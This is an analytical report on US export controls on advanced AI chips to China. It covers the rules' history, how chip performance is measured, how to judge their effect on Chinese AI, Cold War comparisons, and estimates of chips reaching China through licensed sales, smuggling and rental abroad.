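# US chip export controls on China: how to assess their effect on Chinese AI and robotics

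## What the controls restrict, since when, and with what aims

The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips, the machines that make advanced chips, and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. These restrictions are export controls, rules that forbid selling a listed item to a given country or company, or for a given use, without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The core rules date from October 2022. The bureau has changed them repeatedly since, mostly to tighten them, but it loosened them in January 2026.

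Over the same years, Chinese firms have released strong AI models and built large businesses in electric cars, drones and robots. Some people cite this progress as proof that the controls failed, and others as proof that the United States needs them. Much of the disagreement depends on what the rules cover and what officials wanted them to achieve. Cars and drones run largely on mature chips, which are made with older processes and mostly fall outside the controls. The aims officials give for the rules have also changed over time.

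### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. To answer a question, a computer repeatedly multiplies those numbers with the user's input and adds up the results. An AI chip is a processor that carries out many of these multiply-and-add steps at once. Training builds the model by running large amounts of text or other data through it and adjusting the numbers each time. Inference is running the finished model for users.

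According to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), the number of calculations a chip can do per second usually limits training, while memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chip can fetch numbers from its memory, usually limits inference. A model that writes a reply word by word has to read through its stored numbers again for each word, and does fairly little arithmetic with each one.

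No single chip is enough to train a leading AI model. The H100, an AI chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022, peaks at about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a round number for illustration, would take one H100 about 1,600 years and 100,000 perfectly coordinated H100s about six days. Real clusters run well below their peak. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Chris McGuire estimates that the computing power used for a leading training run has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. The largest data centre operating when McGuire wrote, in December 2025, belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI and held the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s, a later version of the H100.

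The controls work by limiting how many advanced AI chips China can get. A few hundred smuggled chips will not train a leading model, but a rule that allows unlimited sales of a slightly weaker chip may restrict very little. To limit how many chips China can make itself, the United States also controls chipmaking machines and memory. Chinese factories struggle to replace the banned Nvidia chips without these machines, and a factory that can make the processor still needs the memory to produce a working AI chip.

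### How the rules measure a chip

The current yardstick comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It is called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The formula doubles it because manufacturers count each step as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally just the speed on the datasheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by bit length puts the formats on one scale. In the agency's own example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip handles several formats, its TPP is the highest result.

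Specifications in Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, allow a comparison of the H100 with the H20, which Nvidia cut down from the same design for the Chinese market:

| | H100 | H20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trillion operations per second, 8-bit | 1,980 | 296 |
| TPP | 1,980 × 8 = 15,840 | 296 × 8 = 2,368 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |

Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence. Below that level, the controls also depend on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 is controlled if its density is 3.2 or more, and one with a TPP of at least 2,400 is controlled if its density is 1.6 or more. The agency added density to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones of the same combined power. For chips in the lower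 band, it created an exception under which the seller notifies the agency and waits 25 days for an objection. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming computers, are exempt if their TPP is under 4,800.

The H20 falls just below these thresholds. Its TPP is 2,368, compared with the threshold of 2,400. Its processor measures roughly 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 2.9, compared with the threshold of 3.2.

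The formula ignores memory, where the H20 is better than the H100. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* estimated that the H20 runs inference about 20 percent faster than the H100, even though its TPP is less than a sixth as high. The 2023 thresholds were therefore much stricter on training than on inference. This difference mattered more over time because developers began to use large amounts of inference in training.

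### 2019 to 2024: from one company to a whole country

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, on the Entity List. Sellers need a licence to supply controlled goods to organisations on the list, so Huawei was cut off from many American parts and much American software. In 2020 the department extended the restriction to foreign factories that use American technology, and Huawei lost TSMC as a supplier. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced chips.

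The rule of 7 October 2022 applied to China as a whole. It blocked sales to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which was released in 2020. It also restricted machines for making advanced chips and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make such chips. Processors counted as advanced if they were made with a 16/14-nanometre process or finer, and the rule set separate limits for two kinds of memory chip. Because the United States claims authority over foreign products made with American technology, the restrictions also apply to factories in Taiwan and elsewhere.

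That first chip rule restricted a chip only if both its processing power and the speed of its links to other chips were high. Nvidia slowed the links and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. A year later the agency wrote that chips outside the rule gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Its 2023 rule, in effect from 17 November, dropped the link-speed test and introduced TPP and performance density, which closed the Chinese market to the A800 and H800.

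The same rule required a licence to supply chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going, and to ship them to a long list of other countries from which they might be sent on to China. The agency had seen reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. It asked cloud companies for comments on possible rules for renting chips, but renting advanced chips in a foreign data centre remained legal for Chinese firms for three more years.

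As McGuire notes, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. Until then, Chinese chip designers could buy this memory from the South Korean and American firms that make most of it. The ban covers only memory sold by itself. Memory inside a finished AI chip may be exported wherever the chip may, so the later approval of the H200 also allowed into China a grade of memory that its makers may not sell there separately.

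### 2025 and 2026: withdrawals, reversals and a new rule on renting

The Biden administration issued two more rules in its last week, in January 2025. One required chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips fall under the strictest AI category, unless the designer has approval or the factory can show otherwise (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The other, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, with countries sorted into tiers. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a law firm's summary, the rule aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to buyers who accept security conditions. Exporters were due to comply with most of it from 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

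US policy on Nvidia's H20 chip changed twice in 2025. In April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, which stopped sales and led the company to take a charge of about $5.5 billion. In July the government reversed that decision, and in August it agreed to grant licences in return for a share of the revenue. In the autumn President Trump refused to allow sales of the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. On 8 December he approved sales of the H200, on condition that the US government received 25 percent of the revenue.

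The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned that approval into a rule on 15 January 2026. For chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s, the agency now judges each application on its merits, where before it presumed a refusal. The seller must meet several conditions:

- Sales to China of a given product may not exceed half of the volume shipped to customers in the United States.
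- American orders may not suffer delay, and production for China may not take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the seller must list any remote users in China and seven other places, among them Russia and Iran.

The back-and-forth is easier to follow as a single quantity, the most powerful Nvidia AI chip that a firm in China could legally buy:

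| Period | Best chip under US rules | TPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before October 2022 | A100 | about 5,000 |
| October 2022 to late 2023 | H800 | about 15,800 |
| Late 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 2,368 |
| April to July 2025 | none without a licence, and no H20 licences | – |
| July to December 2025 | H20, with a licence | 2,368 |
| Since January 2026 | H200, with a licence | about 15,800 |

For the first year, then, the controls did not lower the processing power of a single chip on sale in China at all. They slowed the links between chips. The tight period for legal purchases ran from late 2023 to the end of 2025, and anyone who dates the shortage of chips from October 2022 is starting the clock about a year early. (Chipmaking machines are different, since those restrictions began to bite in 2022.)

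Beijing has also restricted chip imports. The Institute for Progress reported in December 2025 that Chinese regulators had in recent months banned imports of two reduced Nvidia chips, the H20 and the RTX 6000D, ostensibly to promote domestic alternatives. It expected the government to keep creating demand for Chinese chips whatever Washington allowed. McGuire read the refusal of the H20 as a bargaining tactic to obtain better chips. The approval of the H200 soon afterwards is consistent with that reading, though neither source has direct evidence of motive. Whatever the motive, some chips are missing from Chinese data centres because Beijing blocked them when Washington would have licensed them, so an estimate of the American controls' effect that attributes the whole shortage to them will be too high. It is hard to tell by how much, because Beijing's wish for self-sufficiency is partly a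 response to the controls.

The next two steps concerned Chinese companies outside China. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that the Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned firms abroad to a different part of the regulations. When the government stopped enforcing that rule, it became unclear whether the requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026 the agency issued guidance that it did. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) treats the guidance as resolving an ambiguity. NTD's news report *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* instead describes a loophole that the administration had left open for a year, with no clear count of the chips shipped through it. The January 2026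 rule had already mentioned a presumption of refusal for such firms, so the agency seems to have believed that its requirement survived, though this does not show what exporters did in the meantime. The guidance did not oblige data centres to stop using chips they had already received.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the controls to chip rental on 19 November 2026. A seller now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12,000,000, in one data centre or across several that operate as a unit. At 15,840 TPP per chip, that is about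 760 H100s, or less than a three-hundredth of xAI's largest site. The rule also covers a data centre that bought its chips for other customers and later takes on Chinese ones. Centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the agency considers likely places for chips to be diverted. American companies operating there are exempt if the seller files reports. The rule also gives chip factories fewer ways to avoid the presumption of January 2025, and it formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. It is an interim final rule, already in force while the agency takes public comments until 19 January 2027. The agency will decide licence applications for data centres case by case, so how much renting stops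 will depend on those decisions.

### What officials wanted

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the 2022 and 2023 rules on military grounds. It wrote that advanced chips help China modernise its armed forces and its surveillance, and that AI models trained on them could improve the design of weapons of mass destruction. Its concerns included unmanned combat systems, automatic target recognition, guidance for hypersonic weapons and cyberattacks. Whether the rules meet this aim depends on what the Chinese military can do. A strong chatbot from a Chinese company is weak evidence either way, because it shows that the country can train a capable model but not what the armed forces have done with it. Military users may also need far fewer chips than a company serving millions of customers, and a government can send scarce chips to them first.

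Limiting Chinese chipmaking is a separate aim. In the 2023 rule, the agency defended acting in 2022 without a long notice period, arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire the key machines for advanced production and stockpile parts for supercomputers. This aim is easier to check, and the relevant evidence is what Chinese factories can make, how well and in what numbers.

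Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set out a broader aim in a speech in September 2022, three weeks before the first rule. He said that the United States had earlier been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, but that for advanced chips it now had to keep as large a lead as possible. McGuire describes the goal of the chip restrictions similarly, as maximising the American advantage in AI by making it hard for China to develop or run models at scale. Most public argument assumes this aim, usually without mentioning it. It is hard to test because it sets no level at which the policy has succeeded. Chinese models could improve every year, and the controls could still be working if the gap would otherwise have been smaller.

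The January 2026 rule asks for less. It speaks of maintaining American technological superiority, and the conditions on H200 sales are there, in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security, so that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed" those of the United States. Being ahead is enough. The difference is large in practice. The Institute for Progress, which favours tight controls, estimated that with no chip exports and no smuggling the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. With unlimited H200 exports the figure would fall to somewhere between 6.7 and 1.2. Even at 1.2 the United States would be ahead, as the January rule wants, and nearly all of the lead that Sullivan wanted would be gone. (The actual rule caps the volume, so these are the outer limits and not a forecast.)

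The November 2026 rule moved the emphasis back towards denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security wants to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the change as a way to stop firms from using foreign data centres to get around the limits on physical shipments, and again cites military and intelligence uses as the reasons. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, on the ground that they do not pose the same threat. A Chinese retailer may therefore still rent thousands of advanced chips abroad to recommend products, while a laboratory needs a licence to use the same chips to train a language model.

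## State what a handicap would be and compared with what

The effect of the controls on Chinese AI is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. Economists call the world without the controls the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, so anyone who says that the controls worked or failed relies on an estimate of it, often an unstated one. For the capability gap, the number of months by which the best Chinese model trails the best American one, the definition is:

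effect = observed gap − counterfactual gap

Suppose that the observed gap is seven months. The effect then depends entirely on where China would otherwise have been:

| Without the controls, China would have been | Effect of the controls |
| --- | --- |
| nine months behind | 7 − 9 = −2 months (they helped China) |
| seven months behind | 7 − 7 = 0 |
| level | 7 − 0 = 7 months |
| three months ahead | 7 − (−3) = 10 months |

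Neither China's lag nor its progress is enough to show whether the controls work. China also trails in the row where the effect is zero, and it can advance even while the controls slow it down. If the gap was twelve months in 2022 and is seven now, China has caught up by five months, but the controls may still have delayed it by seven months if it would otherwise have drawn level.

"Without the controls" also needs a starting date. Removing only the October 2022 rule leaves earlier restrictions in place, including the one on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The historian Chris Miller, in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), starts from that restriction. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 if the United States had not pressed the Netherlands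 to stop the sale. Removing the controls from 2018 onward therefore implies a much stronger Chinese chip industry than removing them from 2022 onward, so their estimated effect is larger.

### Four outcomes that a shortage can change

A shortage of chips can affect when a capability arrives, how much it costs to reach, how many users a firm can serve and how many experiments its researchers can run. The capability gap measures only the first of these effects.

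An invented example shows how much the four can differ. An American laboratory has 100,000 chips and a Chinese one has 20,000. The final training run for a certain model needs 10,000 chips for two months. Both laboratories can finish it on the same day, and their models will score the same on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. During those two months, however, the American laboratory has 90,000 chips left for customers and experiments, and the Chinese one has 10,000. The Chinese laboratory's fivefold shortage of chips has not delayed this model, but it has left the laboratory with one-ninth as many chips for other work. That may delay later models, since experiments determine what goes into them.

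Real cases show the same separation. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek stopped accepting new users in early 2025, just after its R1 model had impressed the world, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The company blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks a lack of computing power is a far more likely cause. On cost, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same result.

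*From Chips to LLMs*, a 2026 assessment by Kumar and Sahu, finds that the gap between American and Chinese chips has widened while the gap between the two countries' models has narrowed. It also finds that Chinese firms still struggle to deploy large models widely because they lack chips and fast links between chips.

Miller's AI Frontiers article reaches a similarly split conclusion, but with less certainty about deployment. Media reports suggested that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips might be unused, which would count against a severe shortage. This may be partly because state-owned firms bought chips for political reasons and ran their data centres badly. In that case, a good laboratory could be short of chips while many sat idle elsewhere in the country, and a national total would not show its shortage.

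### Allen's counterfactual

Gregory Allen, an adviser at CSIS who earlier worked on AI at the US Defense Department, thinks the first cluster of a million AI chips might have been built in China without the chip controls. He called this "possible, perhaps even likely" in his Senate testimony of December 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*.

The CSIS paper argues that China might already be ahead if its firms had gone on buying the best chips. Before October 2022, leading Chinese firms produced more AI patents than American ones and nearly as many highly cited papers, and they spent nearly as much on data centres. Nvidia also could not make enough chips for everyone, so each one sold to China would have come out of another customer's order, usually an American one. Free sales could therefore have narrowed the gap from both sides. If they had brought a Chinese model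 forward by four months and set its American rival back by two, the gap would have been six months smaller.

The weak point is spending, because it is unclear whether Chinese firms would have kept pace with American ones. At Allen's prices of $25,000 to $60,000 per chip, a million chips cost $25 billion to $60 billion, not counting buildings and power. Chinese firms nearly matched American spending before the boom that followed ChatGPT, but five American companies alone were expected to invest over $450 billion in AI in 2026. Liang said that money had never been his problem and that the chip bans were, but DeepSeek belongs to a rich hedge fund, so it is a poor guide to the rest of the industry.

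Allen's evidence on chipmaking is firmer because it includes a record from before the restrictions. Huawei launched an AI chip made with a 7-nanometre process in 2019, and Nvidia began selling its first 7-nanometre AI chip in 2020. Huawei then lost access to TSMC, which made its chip. Miller thinks that with EUV machines, SMIC would probably have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. That assumes SMIC would have raised the money, bought many machines and learned to use them well, so it is a likely direction more than a forecast of output.

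### The case that controls leak or backfire

Allen has written that controls can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts, and would agree with some critics of the controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that no American export rule can keep frontier AI from spreading, and Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chip controls alone will not prevent China from developing it further. Controls that fail to stop China's progress may still delay it by a year. To contradict Allen, a critic has to claim that so many chips leak through that the delay is close to zero.

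A bolder claim is that the controls backfire, so that China progresses faster with them than it would without them. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* suggests that the controls "may actually be accelerating" China's progress. The usual explanation is that scarce chips force engineers to write more efficient software, and fear of losing foreign supplies pushes Beijing and Chinese firms to build their own.

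Allen replies that every leading AI company was already pursuing efficiency, because it saves money, and that DeepSeek's gains continued an existing trend. He seems right about efficiency in general, but a shortage probably steered DeepSeek towards methods that suit chips with slow links between them.

His reply on home-made substitutes is less decisive. China came to dominate solar cells and made rapid progress in electric cars without American export controls on either, so it does not need controls to spur it to develop its own technology. But he also describes how, in 2019, the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC and its suppliers put more than 800 people to work on replacing American technology, before any significant control applied to YMTC. They feared future controls. Lifting the rules today would not remove that fear, so the questions of what the controls did and what would happen if Washington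 dropped them have different answers.

Kumar and Sahu report that China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from under 10 percent in 2020 to 41 percent in 2025. But this share can rise just because imports fall. Suppose a country makes 10 chips and imports 90. If a ban cuts imports to 15, the domestic share rises from 10 to 40 percent, even though domestic output is still 10 chips and the total has fallen from 100 to 25. To show that controls sped up substitution, a study has to show that domestic output grew faster than it would have without them.

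Each position can be tested if its supporters accept predictions of roughly this kind:

| Claim | What it has to predict | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The controls handicap China | Chinese firms fall behind most in work that needs the most computing power, within a stated time after supply tightens | No loss in date, cost, users or experiments after that time |
| The controls leak too much to matter | Chinese firms get about as many advanced chips as they want, at about the world price | A large, lasting price premium or a clear shortfall |
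| The controls speed up substitutes | Domestic output grows faster than it would have, and eventually more than replaces the lost imports | Output on its earlier trend, or total supply that stays lower |

According to CSIS, there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while Nvidia could legally sell its slightly weakened A800 and H800 chips to China. By early 2024, after the United States had banned those sales, large smuggling operations were running. People do not usually pay smugglers for things they can easily buy legally, so the tighter rule did restrict supply, though smuggling made up part of the loss.

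On the claim about substitutes, Allen cites a 2024 analysis by Bernstein Research, an equity research firm, which found that the difficulty of a technology and the nature of its market predict China's progress in each part of the chip industry better than the strictness of the controls does. This is evidence against the simple claim that controls speed up China's progress, but it is not conclusive. Washington tends to control the most difficult technologies, so slow progress there could come from the difficulty, the controls or both.

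### Why the effects arrive late

A country keeps the chips it bought before a sales ban. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that Chinese firms bought about 790,000 A800s and H800s before the 2023 rule, and DeepSeek trained on a stockpile of this kind. AI chips also last for years; Allen notes that Google's eight-year-old ones are still in full use. New chips need a data centre, and a model trained there needs months of work before release.

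A stockpile of chips loses its value mainly because leading training runs keep growing. At McGuire's growth rate of 4.2 times a year, a stockpile just large enough for one such run today would supply 24 percent of the computing power needed for one after a year, 6 percent after two and a little over 1 percent after three. Better algorithms partly offset this. CSIS cites an estimate that they cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, so old chips can keep producing better models. But the leaders use better algorithms too, and have more chips to run them on. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, told The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that this would probably leave China a fast follower.

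The effect on models should therefore be small at first and larger later. Legal purchases became difficult in late 2023, so a lack of visible damage in 2024 proves very little. In early 2025 the CSIS paper placed the greatest potential impact "still well ahead in the future", which was reasonable at the time.

The claim that the controls' effect has yet to arrive cannot stay reasonable indefinitely. If a Chinese setback shows that the controls work, and a Chinese success shows only that the effect is delayed, no event can count against the controls. Critics can make the same mistake by treating every success as proof of backfire and every setback as a spur to future self-reliance. Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, discusses a report of hundreds of attempts by Chinese military bodies to get Nvidia chips. Many policymakers saw a reason to tighten the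 rules, while Castro thinks the strategy is backfiring. The attempts show that the Chinese military wants the chips, but not how many it got or how it managed without the rest.

A claim that the controls handicap China can be tested if it names a measure, a size and a date in advance. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2025) holds that the controls raise China's costs and lengthen its timelines, but does not say by how much or by when. Miller came closer in July 2025, when he said American firms might train significantly better systems "over the next year or two" as their clusters grew, a period that ends in July 2027. He thought the recent trend pointed the other way. The Stanford estimate that Kumar and Sahu quote, a performance gap of 2.7 percent in March 2026, is consistent with that trend so far.

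### Soviet computers

The Cold War offers a much longer record. From 1949 the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, and computers were among the main targets. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put the American lead at three to more than ten years, depending on the type of equipment, based on when each side first delivered equivalent products. The agency added that counting volume and quality would lengthen the lead by at least several years. Non-communist countries shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the agency suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Even so, it believed that the Soviets had enough computers for their most important military projects, although other users went short.

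Export controls may not have been the main cause of a lead that size. The CIA blamed central planning, secrecy, production quotas and weak incentives for managers. Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* cites a further CIA report, from 1986, that called export controls only "possibly" a factor in the Soviet lag in semiconductors. The controls probably had some effect, though. The 1985 report also expected Soviet progress to depend heavily on Western and Japanese equipment, and said that complete factories from abroad could narrow particular gaps, at least for a time.

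Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, note that the United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them about ten years later, and that the Soviet gap did not close. They conclude that Soviet institutions mattered more than American rules. This is a weak test of what changing the controls did, because a gap can grow or shrink without closing, and the Soviets were smuggling throughout.

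Access may even have done harm. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello 2010) describes how Moscow moved resources from its own computer research to acquiring Western machines and licences in 1967, within months of the United States relaxing its licensing. A 1987 National Academies assessment, *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, likewise suggests that dependence on outdated Western equipment may have preserved or widened the Soviet lag.

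Other writers give the controls more credit. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* assigns them a critical role in the West's victory. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, write that CoCom worked despite poor enforcement. Yet some of their best evidence is about Soviet disorder, such as a truck factory, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer.

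The small effect that most of these studies find does not apply to China. Denying a machine to someone who cannot use it does them little harm. Merton cites a 1975 survey in which 85 percent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand, years after Xerox had sold the country 4,000 photocopiers. Levin and colleagues expected similar organisational problems to hold China back, but they wrote in April 2023, before DeepSeek existed. Chinese AI companies have since used Nvidia chips to build strong models quickly, so each chip denied to them probably does more harm than it would have done to a Soviet ministry. They are also much better able to develop a replacement.

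## Count the chips that reach Chinese firms from abroad

Chinese firms get advanced foreign chips by buying them with the US government's permission, buying them from smugglers, or renting them in data centres outside China. Nobody publishes a total for any of these. Chip companies' accounts give a fair idea of the legal purchases, but estimates of smuggled and rented chips could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

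The chips also differ so much in computing power that a simple count means little, so researchers usually convert them into H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Owners*, a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, divides each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. By this measure, an H20 equals 0.15 of an H100 (296 / 1,980), and Nvidia's newer B200 equals about 2.5. Like TPP, the unit ignores memory, which is the H20's strong point.

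### Licensed sales

Estimates of legal sales start from the revenue that Nvidia and its rival AMD report, which researchers turn into numbers of chips with the help of analysts' estimates and press reports. This works well for the H800 and H20, because Nvidia designed them for China. It works less well for the A100, which Nvidia sold everywhere. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology, uses Epoch AI's data to reach these figures:

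| Chip | Number sold to China | H100s per chip (rounded) | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 197,800 | 0.315 | 62,400 |
| A800 | 121,100 | 0.315 | 38,200 |
| H800 | 116,400 | 1 | 116,400 |
| H20 | 1,495,400 | 0.15 | 223,700 |
| AMD chips | 35,500 | 0.62 | 22,100 |
| Total | 1,966,200 | | 462,800 |

The nearly two million chips amount to about 463,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk gives a 90 percent range of 395,000 to 570,000, which is probably too narrow. CSIS's estimate of 790,000 A800s and H800s is more than three times the 237,500 in this table. If CSIS is right and half of them were H800s, the total rises by about 365,000 H100-equivalents.

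The table leaves out the H200. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 have entered mainland China since Washington allowed the sales in December 2025. King (2026) writes in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that licences reportedly let a single customer buy up to 75,000. US licensing is therefore clearly not the only thing limiting sales.

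Sales figures also include chips that are not yet in use. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers chips to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and a data centre may not start using them until months later. ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have since burned out, either.

### Smuggled chips

CNAS (2023), the Center for a New American Security, guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, or perhaps a few thousand. Later estimates are far higher:

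| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 percent range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | about 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | to end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | to end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The newest of these, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), estimates smuggling from both the export side and the receiving side. On the export side, it lists the cases that prosecutors and journalists have made public, discounts them for false or exaggerated allegations, and scales up to account for undetected smuggling. The last step affects the estimate most. If the known cases come to 100,000 chips, the true total is 125,000 if 80 percent of smuggling is detected and a million if only 10 percent is. Epoch AI's central guess is 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and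 corporate fraud. This method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Reselling the chips is legal within China, so sellers advertise and reporters can find them. The *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. It is much harder to know how many chips each one sells. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but called the data patchy and likely unreliable. Epoch AI's median estimate from the Chinese side is 700,000.

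The three estimates roughly agree, but this is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems because they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI based its count of sellers on the CNAS method. A single case can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after US prosecutors announced charges over servers made by the American company Super Micro.

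Customs records offer a separate check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an Epoch AI analysis by Juniewicz, compares Chinese and Malaysian figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Such gaps can arise without smuggling, for instance when goods made in one country travel through another, and some of the servers may not have held AI chips. But the figure covers only one route, and it fits a total in the hundreds of thousands better than one in the tens of thousands.

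Counts limited to documented chips are tiny. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, found 56 restricted Nvidia chips in six months of purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes. It also found 50 shipments worth $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It counted only chips named in the documents, and thinks the true volume is almost certainly higher.

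### What prosecutors have shown

Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The cases involving Super Micro (141,000) and the Singapore company Megaspeed (111,000) make up nearly 90% of that total.

Prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro in March 2026. They allege that staff sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which passed most of them on to China. The indictment states outright that $510 million worth, shipped in April and May 2025, arrived there, but not that the rest did. Some circumstantial evidence supports the claim that most of the servers reached China. They reportedly went to a company in Bangkok, and Grunewald notes that they would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has a few hundred.

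Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over transactions worth about $390 million, according to Fortune (2025). Prosecutors there also accuse the chief executive of Aperia, an official Nvidia partner, of running a smuggling operation; he has pleaded not guilty. Epoch AI takes only one of its chip totals from a plea deal, the 1,776 H100s in the Hao Global case, which make up less than one percent of its list. Courts have confirmed very little of the overall total so far, and seizures add little more. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reported an interception in October 2026 worth about half a percent of the amount in the Super Micro case.

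The price of smuggled chips may be better evidence of the controls' effect than the number smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that the chips resell for up to 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A premium that large suggests that the controls matter despite the smuggling, and buyers also go without Nvidia's repair service. However, the estimate is based on a handful of reported deals, and prices may have changed since.

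### Chips rented abroad

Renting was legal for years because the rules applied to selling and shipping chips, and a rented chip stays where it is. A company from Singapore or the United States could buy advanced chips, install them in Malaysia and let a Chinese customer run programs on them over the internet. According to Grunewald, the main condition was that neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company was headquartered in China. Cloud companies also had to screen customers against sanctions lists.

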